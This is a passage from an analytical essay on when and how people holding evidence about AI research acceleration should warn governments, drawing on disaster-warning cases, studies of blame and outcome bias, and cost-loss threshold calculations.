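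The experts' conclusion on March 31 was accurate but easy to misread, because "not a sure precursor" can easily sound like "not a sign of anything". All-geo, a geologists' blog, suggests a similar confusion between "no elevated risk" and "no risk", in a city where a large earthquake was always possible. The statement "We have found no proof that AI has doubled the pace of research" has the same problem. It could mean that a good test ruled out a doubling, that a weak test could not detect one, or that nobody looked very hard. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied so widely that they neither proved a doubling nor ruled out nearly a tripling.

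How much a negative result should reassure people depends on the test. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that the pace of AI progress has doubled. They commission a test that would detect a real doubling 60% of the time and would wrongly report one 10% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to 16%, about half what it was. Most governments would still not want to ignore a 16% chance of something they considered dangerous. Someone who reports only that the test found no doubling leaves the audience to guess whether the remaining chance is 16% or close to zero.

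She should also ask what people will stop doing if they believe her. In L'Aquila, people stopped going outside after a shock. A government told that AI acceleration is under control might cancel plans to hire inspectors or delay rules it was about to adopt. If those measures would be sensible even at a 16% chance, she can say so in the same statement. She should wait for the assessment to finish before describing its result, which De Bernardinis did not do. Experts who let an official or a company speak for them can ask to see the wording first and correct it publicly if it is wrong.

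The legal risk carries over less directly. De Bernardinis was a public official in Italy, where prosecutors can treat careless reassurance as manslaughter, and relatives could tell the courts about individual victims' habits. Harm from AI acceleration would probably reach people through many decisions by companies and governments, so it would be much harder to show that one calming statement caused a particular injury. A company might still have to answer to investors or regulators it had misled. The earthquake also exposed the false reassurance within a week, whereas a false statement that AI progress is under control could go unchallenged for years.

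Jordan and colleagues recommended that Italy regularly publish earthquake probabilities, using forecasting systems that scientists keep testing, and set alert thresholds in advance by weighing costs and benefits. Italian scientists have since built the country's first official system of this kind, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Experts Defend Operational Earthquake Forecasting*. With regular figures, officials have less need to call a special meeting when someone starts a panic, and residents can see when the probability has risen, even if it is still low. AI companies could also publish estimates of acceleration on a fixed schedule, but the ranges would have to be wide because there aren't thousands of past events to test them against, as there are for earthquakes.

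## Why false alarms and missed warnings are blamed differently

The officials who emptied hospitals in Tuscany after the L'Aquila convictions had reason to think they would be blamed less for a false alarm than for a missed warning. Blame is asymmetric when equally sensible decisions are punished differently depending on which of these errors they lead to. An official who ignores clear signs of a flood deserves more blame than one who evacuates a town on reasonable grounds and sees no flood, so punishing the first more harshly is not asymmetric blame.

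False alarms have ended careers, though there are good reasons to expect missed warnings to be punished more heavily.

### Visible victims and scattered costs

A missed warning leaves identifiable victims, whose families can ask what officials knew. A false alarm usually does a little harm to each of many people, and few of them will campaign over a lost day's work.

Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, give rough estimates of what false alarms and missed eruptions cost. For Whakaari, a New Zealand island volcano whose 2019 eruption killed 22 people, they assume that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one in five missed eruptions causes a catastrophe costing $20 million. A missed eruption therefore costs $4 million on average, as much as eight false alarms. At Ontake in Japan, where 63 people died in 2014, they estimate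 that acting on their forecasts would have cut losses by about 90% but caused 40 false alarms.

Forty false alarms for one eruption may be worthwhile for the public, but they would be miserable for whoever had to announce them. Closing Whakaari takes money from the same few tour operators each time, and they know whom to complain to, while the visitors saved by a closure may never find out. The benefit can also take a long time to arrive. At Ruapehu, another New Zealand volcano, the modeled warnings had cost more than doing nothing by the end of the study period, because no deadly eruption had occurred. An official who served in those years would have had only false alarms to show for the policy, even if it was sound.

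### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the habit of rating a decision by how it turned out, even when the result gives no information about whether the decision was sensible. Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) demonstrated it with students, but the first experiment had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of that experiment with 692 people recruited online.

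All participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Some participants read that the man chose the operation himself, and others that his doctor chose it. Half of each group then learned that the operation succeeded, and half that it failed. They rated the decision from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

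| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Doctor | 1.81 | 0.45 |

The odds were the same in every version, so the result gave participants no reason to change their rating of the decision, but they still rated it lower after a failure. Even the 44 participants who thought outcomes should not count did this, at 0.96 against 1.71. The drop was larger when the doctor had decided on the patient's behalf, and anyone who decides whether to warn the public is closer to the doctor's position than the patient's.

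It can still be reasonable to judge officials by results, because the public rarely knows what an official knew, whereas the participants knew everything the doctor knew. If a flood kills people without a warning, the deaths are some evidence that somebody was careless. The less an audience can see of the reasoning, the more sense it makes to rely on the result. Outsiders can see very little of the evidence on AI acceleration, so a holder who wants people to judge her decision by its quality needs a record of what she knew at the time that someone independent can later inspect.

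Outcome bias should increase blame for false alarms as well as missed warnings, since both are bad results. An experiment on terrorism suggests why missed warnings may still attract more anger. In *A policy maker's dilemma*, McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) asked 111 Princeton students how much they would blame the government for failing to prevent various attacks on American landmarks, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Blame averaged 3.50 for attacks with a hijacked plane and 2.90 for attacks with a truck bomb, even though the students thought the truck bomb was more likely (4.70 out of 10, against 3.69 for the plane). How likely a student thought an attack was had almost no relation to how much they blamed the government for it.

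The students may have thought, with good reason, that a second attack using planes would be easier to prevent than a truck bomb, since hijackers had already used planes in 2001 and the government controls airport security. But further experiments in the same article found that people who learned how unlikely an attack had been still blamed the government just as much after it happened. If that holds for other hazards, a holder who stayed silent because the chance was only 5% can't expect to be blamed less for that reason if the event occurs.

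Hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, adds to the difficulty. Todorov described it in WYSO's *To dodge blame officials prepare public for worst* (2011), a radio report from the week after Hurricane Irene. If the pace of AI progress later turns out to have doubled, critics may well remember only the top of METR's range of estimates for Anthropic and ask why nobody acted on it.

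McGraw said in the same report that people don't get as outraged at officials who exaggerate a storm as at officials who promise safety before a house is destroyed. That sounds right, but his experiment covered only attacks that the government failed to stop, so it did not test how people judge a government that raises a false alarm.

### Four decisions from the 1970s and 1980s

Nevado del Ruiz, a volcano in Colombia, erupted on the night of November 13, 1985, after about a year of unrest. A hazard map from the previous month had shown the town of Armero in the path of mudflows, but officials hesitated to evacuate it, partly because of the cost of an unnecessary evacuation. The mudflows took more than two hours to arrive, but most residents were still in town, and about 23,000 people died there and nearby.

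In the summer of 1976, officials on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe made the opposite choice. After explosions of steam and ash at the volcano La Soufrière, they evacuated about 70,000 people for more than three months, but the large eruption they feared never came. Claude Allègre, who directed the geophysics institute in Paris, had argued that the danger was serious. Haroun Tazieff, the institute's head of volcanology, had publicly insisted that it was not. Tazieff was right about the outcome, but he lost his post after the quarrel. Both men later served in the French government.

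These two cases fit the usual view. Ardid and colleagues cite them as evidence of asymmetry, writing that the Guadeloupe evacuation was later considered justified while the failure at Ruiz drew lasting criticism. They misdate the Ruiz eruption and confuse Guadeloupe's volcano with one of the same name on Saint Vincent, so their history needs some caution. The two decisions also differed in quality. Armero had a map showing the danger and high ground within reach, so its officials may simply have deserved more blame.

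The American swine flu program of 1976 is a counterexample. A soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a new influenza virus that resembled the one then thought responsible for the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, who headed the federal disease-control agency, recommended vaccinating almost the whole population, and most of the scientists the government consulted agreed. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the feared pandemic never came. The vaccine caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in about one in 100,000 recipients. The government stopped the program in December, and early in 1977 the incoming administration removed Sencer.

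New administrations often replace senior officials, so the false alarm may not have been the only reason Sencer lost his job. But unlike most false alarms, this one involved patients who could blame the response for their diagnosed illness. Sencer might have kept his job if the government had spent the same money on vaccine that stayed in a warehouse.

In 1973 Israel raised a false alarm and then, within five months, missed a real attack. That spring its army prepared for an Egyptian attack by raising its readiness and calling up some reserves, although Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. No attack came in May. David Elazar, the chief of staff who had favored the preparations, kept his post, but the expense made him look overcautious and Zeira look wise. When Egyptian and Syrian forces gathered again in the autumn, Zeira still thought war unlikely, and the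 government put off full mobilization until the morning of October 6. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

An official commission recommended removing both Elazar and Zeira. It did not hold the prime minister, Golda Meir, responsible, but public anger continued and she resigned. The missed warning brought much heavier punishment than the false alarm, and some of it fell on Elazar, who had prepared for war in May. The false alarm did its damage by raising the standing of Zeira, who had doubted it. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, later said that he had considered attacking in May and postponed it, so the Israeli preparations may have been premature rather than mistaken.

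### The Valencia floods

On October 29, 2024, a type of storm known in Spain as a DANA caused floods in the region of Valencia. The national weather service had issued its highest warning that morning, but the regional government did not send an alert to people's phones until 8:11 p.m., when water had already swept through several towns. El Plural's *La jueza de la DANA eleva el recuento de víctimas mortales* (2026) reports that two years later the investigating judge raised the death toll to 234, with five more cases under study.

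The regional president, Carlos Mazón, had spent several hours that day at lunch with a journalist. He stepped down in November 2025 after mounting criticism, according to *Valencia court rejects trial for ex-regional leader over devastating 2024 floods* (2026). The judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, wanted to investigate him for manslaughter, but because he was a regional deputy, a higher court had to agree. In March 2026 its five judges unanimously refused.

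Ara's *The Valencian High Court rejects indicting Mazón* explains the court's reasoning. Regional law puts the minister responsible for emergencies in sole command. It gives the president's government a specific duty to act only if the president declares a catastrophic emergency, and Mazón never declared one. A suspicion that he could have saved lives was not enough to indict him. A future president who reads the decision will see that declaring an emergency creates a legal duty that staying silent avoids, though the court did not suggest that Mazón held back to protect himself.

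The minister in command was Salomé Pradas. In October 2026 Ruiz Tobarra found "clear indications" that Pradas and Emilio Argüeso, who had run the emergency agency, could have prevented deaths in one district. RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026) adds that Ruiz Tobarra also faulted the wording of the phone alert, so they were still open to blame even though it was sent. Neither has stood trial. *La macrocausa por la DANA en Valencia alcanza 71 tomos* (Pellicer Terol, 2026) reports that by late October the file ran to 71 volumes and 690 statements, and that several lawyers doubted the investigation could close before April 2027.

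*Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat* (Marco, 2026) describes Mazón as a party to the case with the standing of a kind of "potential suspect". Prosecutors are also studying whether he gave false testimony to the Spanish parliament, according to *La Fiscalía estudia si Mazón cometió un delito de falso testimonio* (El Plural, 2026). An official who isn't charged over a missed warning can therefore still be charged over his account of it.

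In an earlier order quoted by Crónica Económica, the Valencian high court had already agreed with prosecutors that a set of complaints assigned criminal responsibility by looking only at the result, without identifying what each accused person had done. Requiring complaints to identify each person's actions guards against outcome bias, but it also favors officials who share a decision so widely that nobody can tell who made it.

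### Are missed warnings always punished more?

The swine flu program is enough to show that false alarms are sometimes punished. But a handful of famous cases can't show how often each error is punished, because people remember spectacular failures. History books would not mention a forecaster who lost a promotion after three unnecessary evacuations, or an official who suppressed evidence of a danger that, by luck, hurt nobody.

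The cases suggest that punishment is more likely when identifiable people are harmed and critics can trace the harm to a named official's decision. Both conditions held in Valencia and in the swine flu program. Evacuees in Guadeloupe lost months of normal life, but they came home alive. The harm at Armero was far greater than in the other cases, but so many national and local bodies had hesitated that it was hard to blame one person.

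### How the fear of blame changes warnings

Suppose an official decides whether to warn of a disaster by minimizing the blame she expects, without considering the harm to the public. She expects 10 units of blame for a missed warning and 1 for a false alarm. If the chance of disaster is 10%, silence brings an expected 1 unit of blame (10% of 10) and a warning brings 0.9 (90% of 1), so she warns. If she instead expects 1 unit for a missed warning and 10 for a false alarm, she stays silent even when the chance of disaster is 90%, because silence brings an expected 0.9 units (90% of 1) and a warning brings 1 (10% of 10).

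When people are penalised for missed warnings, they warn too often, which protects them more than it protects the people who hear the warnings. Penalties for false alarms lead people to stay silent instead, and fear of the consequences of a false alarm helped cause such silence in Colombia. New Zealand's National Emergency Management Agency keeps its alerts rare for fear of warning fatigue, but it also has to consider "missed alerts", when people believe they should have received a warning and did not.

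Officials can also look for a course that nobody can blame them for. In *The Blame Game*, the political scientist Christopher Hood traces how blame avoidance shapes both the way governments present their actions and the way they organize themselves. Officials issuing a warning might say that a disaster "cannot be excluded", which will sound prudent whether or not the disaster happens. They might also organize the work so that a committee or another agency makes the decision. Hood argues that blame can be useful, because it can help to establish who is responsible for what. An official who faced no blame would also have less reason to read the evidence carefully.

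McGraw and colleagues propose giving government risk analysts fixed terms, so that they would not lose their jobs over one unlikely catastrophe and would have less reason to inflate risks. But a fixed term would also protect a careless analyst until it expired, and it would not have helped anyone in Valencia, where the threat is prosecution.

### Which way blame runs for people with evidence about AI

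Nobody has been publicly held to account for missing an acceleration warning, so there are no cases to count. Any claim about whether false alarms or missed warnings draw more blame has to rest on reasoning about incentives, which people may not follow.

An employee of an AI company who warns outsiders could lose her job and her shares, and perhaps be sued successfully for breaching confidentiality. She would face these consequences quickly and alone, even if she were right. If she says nothing and harm follows, she may be one of hundreds of employees who saw the same charts, and outsiders may never learn that she saw them. Her incentives favor silence unless the law protects her or she has already decided to leave. They may change if her name is on an internal safety assessment, because investigators could then trace the decision to her.

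A company selling shares has different incentives depending on whom it is warning. In the United States, investors can sue if a company leaves a serious known risk out of its offering documents, but they have little to sue over if it lists a risk that never materializes. That encourages companies to over-warn investors. A company has more reason to stay quiet with governments, because a direct warning could bring restrictions on its own research, although some critics regard such warnings as marketing. Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is consistent with the incentive to over-warn but also with the company simply reporting what it believed.

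An outside evaluator such as METR needs the company's permission to see the evidence. A company that dislikes an alarming report can refuse access next time without giving a reason, and the public may not notice. But if a reassuring report turns out to be wrong, the evaluator may lose the reputation that makes its reports worth reading. The evaluator is therefore safest giving a wide range of estimates with many qualifications, which is hard to tell apart from what an honest evaluator with weak data would write. METR has still criticized Anthropic's risk reports in public, so the pressure is evidently not overwhelming. A contract that guaranteed access for several years, whatever the evaluator published, would reduce the pressure further and would work much like McGraw and colleagues' fixed terms.

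A government official may be blamed more for a false alarm about AI than for a missed warning, the reverse of the usual pattern in disasters. If she restricts AI research because of a false alarm, the cost falls on a few large companies with lawyers, lobbyists and a precise figure for their losses. If she ignores a true warning, the resulting harm would be hard to trace to her, and she can say that she relied on the company's own assessment. Her position is closer to that of officials at Whakaari, who would hear from the tour operators after every closure, than to that of officials facing a flood.

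That could change suddenly if an AI system caused a disaster with identifiable victims and investigators found an earlier warning in an official's files. Her successors would have the same reason to over-warn as Italian officials had after L'Aquila. A government that had ignored tentative evidence for years might start responding to much weaker evidence, mainly because the penalties had changed.

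## How much confidence should come before a warning

An official who put the public's interest ahead of avoiding blame would compare the burden of acting on a warning with the harm that acting prevents. Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss rule. It gives a warning threshold, the probability of the event above which warning is better than silence. The rule takes a few lines to derive, but several of its assumptions are doubtful for AI.

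### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of acting on a warning, L the loss that acting prevents if the event happens, and p the probability of the event. If people act on a warning, the audience bears C whether or not the event happens. Without a warning, the expected loss is p × L. A warning is therefore justified when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. If acting costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 100, the threshold is 1%.

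*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, running up the hill costs $60. If they stay put and there is a wolf, they lose three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. So the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to 90% of his warnings could be false even if he judged every chance correctly. The villagers gave up on him after two or three false alarms, which would have been too soon if he had been honest.

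With a 1% warning threshold, the share of warnings that are false depends on how far above 1% the forecaster's probabilities tend to be. If her probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, only about half of her warnings would be false by Roulston and Smith's formula, because many would come at high probabilities. But strong evidence of a rare event is usually scarce. If most of her warnings came at a probability of 2% or 3%, about 97 or 98 in 100 would be false, even though all of them would be justified.

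For an acceleration warning, the event might be that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. L is then the average harm that acting would prevent if that were true, including cases in which a doubling turns out to be harmless. If a doubling led to a disaster that did 500 units of harm one time in five and otherwise did no harm, and acting would prevent the disaster, L would be 100. A holder who could measure the pace of AI progress perfectly would still have to estimate L. Similarly, *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) notes that the ability to forecast shaking is limited even when the source of the earthquake is known.

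The rule also needs a real probability, and many scores that look like probabilities are not. Ardid and colleagues applied cost-loss reasoning to a computer model that scores the danger of an eruption from 0 to 1. For Ontake, they put the cost of a false alarm at $1 million a day and the loss from a missed eruption at $400 million, which makes the threshold 0.25%. They had the model raise the alarm only at a score of 0.8, but that score did not mean an 80% chance of an eruption. The model raised 40 false alarms at Ontake for a single eruption, so only about 1 alarm in 41, or 2.4%, was true. That is still roughly ten times the threshold, so the alarms were worth having. Mistaking the score for a probability would suggest that officials should be nearly certain before closing a mountain. Likewise, an AI system that scores 80% on a test of research skills does not give an 80% chance that AI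 research is accelerating.

### What a positive test means when the event is rare

Suppose 2% of AI companies double their pace of progress in a given year. A test detects 90% of real doublings, but also reports a doubling at 5% of the companies where there was none. Among 1,000 companies, 20 have doubled their pace, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 67 flagged companies have doubled their pace, or about 27%. Many people would guess 90%, because they overlook how rare doublings are.

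Matthews (2025) explains the same fallacy with cancer screening and gives the calculation using odds. The test is 18 times as likely to be positive when there is a doubling as when there isn't (90% divided by 5%). The odds before the test are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, so after a positive result they are 18 to 49, which is again about 27%. Odds make it easy to add more evidence. A positive result from a second, independent test would multiply them by 18 again and raise the chance to 87%. If both tests relied on the same internal data, the second would add much less.

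After the same positive test, an official who thought beforehand that 0.2% of companies double their pace would put the chance of a doubling at about 3%, while one who started at 20% would put it at 82%. A holder can help both by reporting, along with her own conclusion, how often the test catches real doublings and how often it raises false alarms. For AI she would have to estimate those rates, because nobody has a collection of confirmed doublings to try a test on.

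With a threshold of 1%, the holder in this example should warn about every company before testing any of them, because the 2% starting chance is already above the threshold. She should stay silent only after a negative test, which would lower the chance to about 0.2%. But if the test takes a week, she would do better to run it before warning anyone. The 1% threshold looks reckless partly because it rests on the assumption that a false alarm does no harm beyond the wasted response.

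### Adding the cost of lost trust

Suppose that a false alarm also costs Kf in future trust, and a missed warning costs Km. If the holder warns, the expected cost is now C + (1 − p) × Kf, because she loses trust only if the event does not happen. If she stays silent, it is p × (L + Km). Warning is better when

p > (C + Kf) / (L + Kf + Km).

If C is 1 and L is 100, adding a Kf of 10 raises the threshold from 1% to 10%. If a missed warning also loses 50 in trust, the threshold falls to about 7%. Someone who worries only about false alarms will therefore set the threshold too high, though not by much in this example.

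In the formula, lost trust stands for protection that people will lose later. Suppose a false alarm now would make the audience 10 percentage points less likely to act on the holder's next true warning, and acting on that warning would prevent another loss of 100. The false alarm then removes about 10 units of future protection. If she has only an even chance of giving another true warning, it removes about 5. If she will never warn again, it removes none, unless her mistake makes people doubt other warners too. Her fear for her own job doesn't belong in the formula, although it may well affect what she does.

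Paté-Cornell (1986), in *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, built a fuller model that includes how people's memory of earlier alerts affects their response, as well as the trade-off between fewer false alerts and a longer lead time. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, she illustrates the idea with a smoke alarm: people switch it off if it is too sensitive, and the fire spreads too far before anyone reacts if it isn't sensitive enough. She also notes that missed signals reduce trust, which is the reason for including Km, and that choosing a threshold requires a value judgment about the two errors.

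Roulston and Smith calculated how far the warning threshold should rise if false alarms make people stop complying. In their simplest case, the share of people who comply equals the threshold, so if a forecaster warns whenever the probability exceeds 10%, only 10% of people comply. The table shows the results when probabilities are spread evenly and acting costs almost nothing.

| Forecaster warns above | Share of people who comply | Share of losses preceded by a warning | Share of losses prevented |
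|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 99% | 10% |
| 30% | 30% | 91% | 27% |
| 58% | 58% | 66% | 38% |
| 90% | 90% | 19% | 17% |

The best threshold for issuing a warning is about 58%, even though acting is nearly free. Britain's Met Office was then using a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather. With a more forgiving audience and an action that costs 1% of the loss, the best threshold is about 30%, and using it instead of a 1% threshold cuts the expected cost by more than half.

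These results assume that false alarms reduce compliance, and the tornado studies disagree about whether they do so by much. Roulston and Smith also found that a higher threshold reduces the expected cost by less than 5% when strong evidence is rare and the audience is very intolerant of false alarms, because such an audience responds only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever come. Acceleration warnings may be closer to this case, which would weaken the argument for holding them back to protect credibility.

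*Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* describes a flood-warning model in which public trust depends on the warning system's recent successes and failures. The best threshold there also balances false alarms against missed floods. But real audiences may not weigh the two errors as carefully as these models do. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, by Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, reports a laboratory experiment in which the amount people would pay for a warning signal did not fully reflect the cost of its false positives when a bad event was unlikely. People might therefore at first welcome a source prone to false alarms. They might resent it later, though that is a guess.

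### How many false alarms per wolf

Some people who worry about AI conclude from the simple rule that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a wasted trip up the hill, a good lookout should accept up to 99 false alarms for every real wolf. They think the fear of being mocked for "crying wolf" keeps people with real concerns about AI quiet. They would rather society record each warner's predictions in detail, with probabilities, and score them properly.

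The shepherd's neighbors may have less to lose from a wolf attack than he does, relative to the trouble of a trip to the field. Suppose each trip is a loss of 1 for everyone, and an attack is a loss of 100 for the shepherd but only 10 for a neighbor who owns fewer sheep. If the shepherd shouts whenever the chance of a wolf reaches 5%, he is right to do so given his own losses. But the neighbor loses 20 by making twenty trips and saves 10 on average, so she is better off staying home. Once she works this out, she will ignore the next shout, even if there is a wolf. Her reasoning is sound, and a better record of the shepherd's forecasts would only confirm her decision.

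Someone who warns about AI could easily be in the shepherd's position. A safety researcher who calls for a halt to AI research would bear little of the cost herself, while officials would have to answer for lost investment and perhaps for a rival country catching up. She should include everyone's costs and losses when she estimates C and L. Even then, a warning that is justified for society as a whole may fail because the people who have to act on it would lose by doing so.

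Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters give only probabilities, so that users can apply their own thresholds. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested whether people do this. In each of 100 rounds, students either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. Different groups saw the probability of the loss, a recommendation based on it, both, or neither. Recommendations worked better when the right choice was the one students would have made without a forecast. When students needed to choose differently, probabilities worked better, because false alarms did more damage to recommendations given alone. Giving both kept most of the advantages of each. Explaining how the recommendation was derived was a poor substitute for giving the probability.

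That gives some support to telling a government both the probability and the action it calls for. However, the chance of a loss in the experiment averaged 50%, and people find a probability like 2% much harder to use.

### Losses that are unknown or enormous

Nobody can put a reliable price on the harm from AI progress that outruns human oversight. Even a single life has no agreed value. Ardid and colleagues cite official figures of $2.7 million in New Zealand and $12.5 million in the United States. But the rule requires only a comparison, so a rough range may be enough. If acting costs 1 and the loss is between 20 and 2,000, the threshold for warning is between 5% and 0.05%. A holder who puts the probability at 27% should therefore warn for any loss in that range, but if she puts it at 1%, her decision depends on a guess about the loss.

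A harder problem is that a large enough loss seems to justify any alarm. If the loss would be a million times the harm done by acting, a one-in-a-million chance is enough to justify a warning, and almost any rumor about an AI laboratory would meet that threshold. One answer is that acting can also cause large losses. A halt to AI research could delay medical treatments or let a less careful developer take the lead, and someone could invent a small chance that the halt itself leads to catastrophe. Another answer is that a person who estimates a chance as one in a million has a much greater chance than one in a million of having reasoned badly, so her estimate isn't very reliable.

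Lost trust gives a third answer. If false alarms make people less likely to heed the next warning, and that warning concerns an equally large loss, then Kf grows with L. Suppose Kf is always 10% of L. With a loss of 100 the threshold is 10%, and with a loss of a million it is still about 9%. A holder who expects to need her audience again therefore can't use high stakes to excuse a careless warning. This answer is weaker for someone who has only one warning to give, since she has less reason to save her credibility.

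### One-off events, races and audiences that do not act

The cost-loss rule minimizes average cost over many decisions. It can still make sense for runaway AI progress, which might happen only once, because a government faces many different one-off threats. If the government applies the rule to all of them, the costs and savings can average out across the set. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) reexamined the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Analysts misread the Japanese fleet's radio silence, which was itself informative. Each possible attack had a fairly low probability, but the consequences were so serious that a careful estimate might still have helped decision-makers.

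A one-off event does make the estimate of p less reliable. *Early warning systems* (Heyen, Diekert and colleagues, 2025) discusses statistical signs that can appear before a complex system changes suddenly and irreversibly. Researchers can look for such signs in the records of systems that have already changed. No AI company's records yet contain a confirmed runaway, so a holder has to rely on analogy and judgment, and she should say so when she gives her figure.

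The rule also assumes that a warning doesn't make the danger worse. *Warning* (2026) describes how even informative warnings can backfire by drawing attention to behavior that is usually rewarding, such as texting while driving. People who rely on their own experience tend to give rare bad outcomes too little weight. An announcement that AI has doubled one company's research pace could backfire similarly, because rivals might hear mainly that the method works. Suppose a public warning does 5 units of this harm whether or not the doubling is real. With C at 1 and L at 100, the threshold rises from 1% to 6%. If the holder can warn a government privately, she may avoid most of that harm.

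Warnings can also calm a race. Basak and Zhou (2025), in *Panics and Early Warnings*, model people who might attack a sound institution because they fear others will, as in a bank run. An alert system that promptly reports real trouble gives them a reason to wait for the alert, and this prevents the panic. If AI companies trusted somebody to report when a rival was speeding up, they might not need to speed up in response to rumors. But people in the model are unsure whether they should attack, whereas an AI company may see an advantage in moving first whatever its rivals do.

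Finally, the audience may not act. If the chance that it will is 50%, C and L count for half as much in the formula, but a false alarm still loses the full amount of trust. With Kf at 10 and Km at zero, the threshold rises from 10% to 17.5%. If the chance of action is 10%, the threshold is about 50%. Adding a Km of 50 lowers that to about 14%, because the audience can't later complain that it wasn't warned, even if it ignored the warning.

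Theorists disagree about what a distrusted warner would do. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* models an agency that wants people to respond today but also to keep its reputation for later threats. The agency plays threats down when its reputation is low, sometimes exaggerates them when it is high, and is fully candid only in between. Akakpo, Boucher and Boucher (2018), in *Optimal Credible Warnings*, found instead that low credibility leads an official to issue flood warnings at lower probabilities. If the forecasts include unrealistic extremes, frequent false alerts and low trust can persist.

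In the formula, low credibility can raise or lower the threshold for warning. It makes people less likely to act, which raises the threshold, but it also leaves less trust to lose, which lowers it. If the chance of action is 50% and a false alarm loses only 2 units of trust instead of 10, the threshold is about 5%, compared with 10% for a trusted warner. These models describe what benefits the warner, so they don't justify copying an agency that exaggerates because it can get away with it.

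A warning may also fail because nobody wants to be the first to act on it. Grace (2021) describes the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that fire alarms help mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. He thinks no future development in AI will make it socially acceptable to act on fear of the technology. If he is right, a first warning may persuade officials privately without getting any of them to act. It could still make a second warning from someone else easier to act on, a benefit the formula leaves out.

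### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments rarely set explicit thresholds for how much evidence a policy needs, so they argue about it case by case. Since 2024, the argument over AI has centered on calls for "evidence-based" policy. Supporters warn that acting too early can produce useless or harmful measures, though they accept that waiting can leave society exposed. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers wrote in 2024 that the risks addressed by any "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence.

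*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes that passage and objects that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. Companies choose what to disclose, and harms that are new or hard to measure leave little evidence before they occur. The paper also compares the debate with those over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which companies called for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

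The tobacco comparison shows that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is wrong whenever it suits them. Many predicted dangers were exaggerated. Casper and colleagues' point about disclosure is stronger. When the companies subject to regulation hold the best evidence, a high standard of proof rewards them for withholding it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) discusses a related danger called information capture, in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the sheer volume and complexity of what they submit. A regulator could therefore receive too much material and still lack the evidence it needs.

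The kind of evidence matters as much as the amount. Paté-Cornell's example is her own work on the tiles that protected the space shuttle from heat. In 1990 she and a colleague put the risk of a tile-related disaster at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, partly because technicians had found that some tiles were poorly glued. NASA thought this too high and had a contractor redo the analysis. The contractor counted only tiles that had come off in flight, and only one had done so in 68 flights, so the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, it returned to about 1 in 1,000. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on reentry after debris damaged its heat shield. The accident does not clearly vindicate her estimate, because the debris seems to have struck first at the edge of the wing, a part she had mostly not studied. But the contractor's method had the weakness that Casper and colleagues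 describe, since it counted a danger only after it had begun to do damage.

The two sides agree more than the titles of their articles suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because rules on registration, outside risk assessment, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would produce the missing evidence. Supporters of evidence-based policy also want more testing before release, more disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers. The two sides differ mainly over how much of this to require by law, and over whether calls for evidence will be used as an excuse to wait.

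Registration imposes little burden, so in cost-loss terms a low probability of harm is enough to justify it. Casper and colleagues call the burden of some extra paperwork practically negligible beside the risks. That is plausible for registration, but an outside assessment of a company's confidential research is more burdensome and could leak secrets. Requiring too many reports could also obscure the few that matter, as happened with the hospital alarms. These are reasons to choose process rules carefully rather than reject them all.

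### Why a cheap request needs less confidence

How confident a holder needs to be before warning people depends on what she wants them to do. *Quantitative Protocols for Decision-Making in Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Woo, 2017) matches possible actions during a series of earthquakes to the probability of a large one, taking into account the ratio of the loss an action would prevent (L) to its cost (C). The larger L/C is, the lower the probability needed to justify the action. The invented figures below apply the same idea to three requests about AI.

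| Request to a government | Cost (C) | Loss prevented (L) | Threshold | Trust lost if wrong (Kf) | Threshold including trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the company for its data | 0.1 | 5 | 2% | 0.1 | 4% |
| Train inspectors and draft rules | 1 | 20 | 5% | 1 | 10% |
| Halt the research for a year | 30 | 80 | 38% | 10 | 44% |

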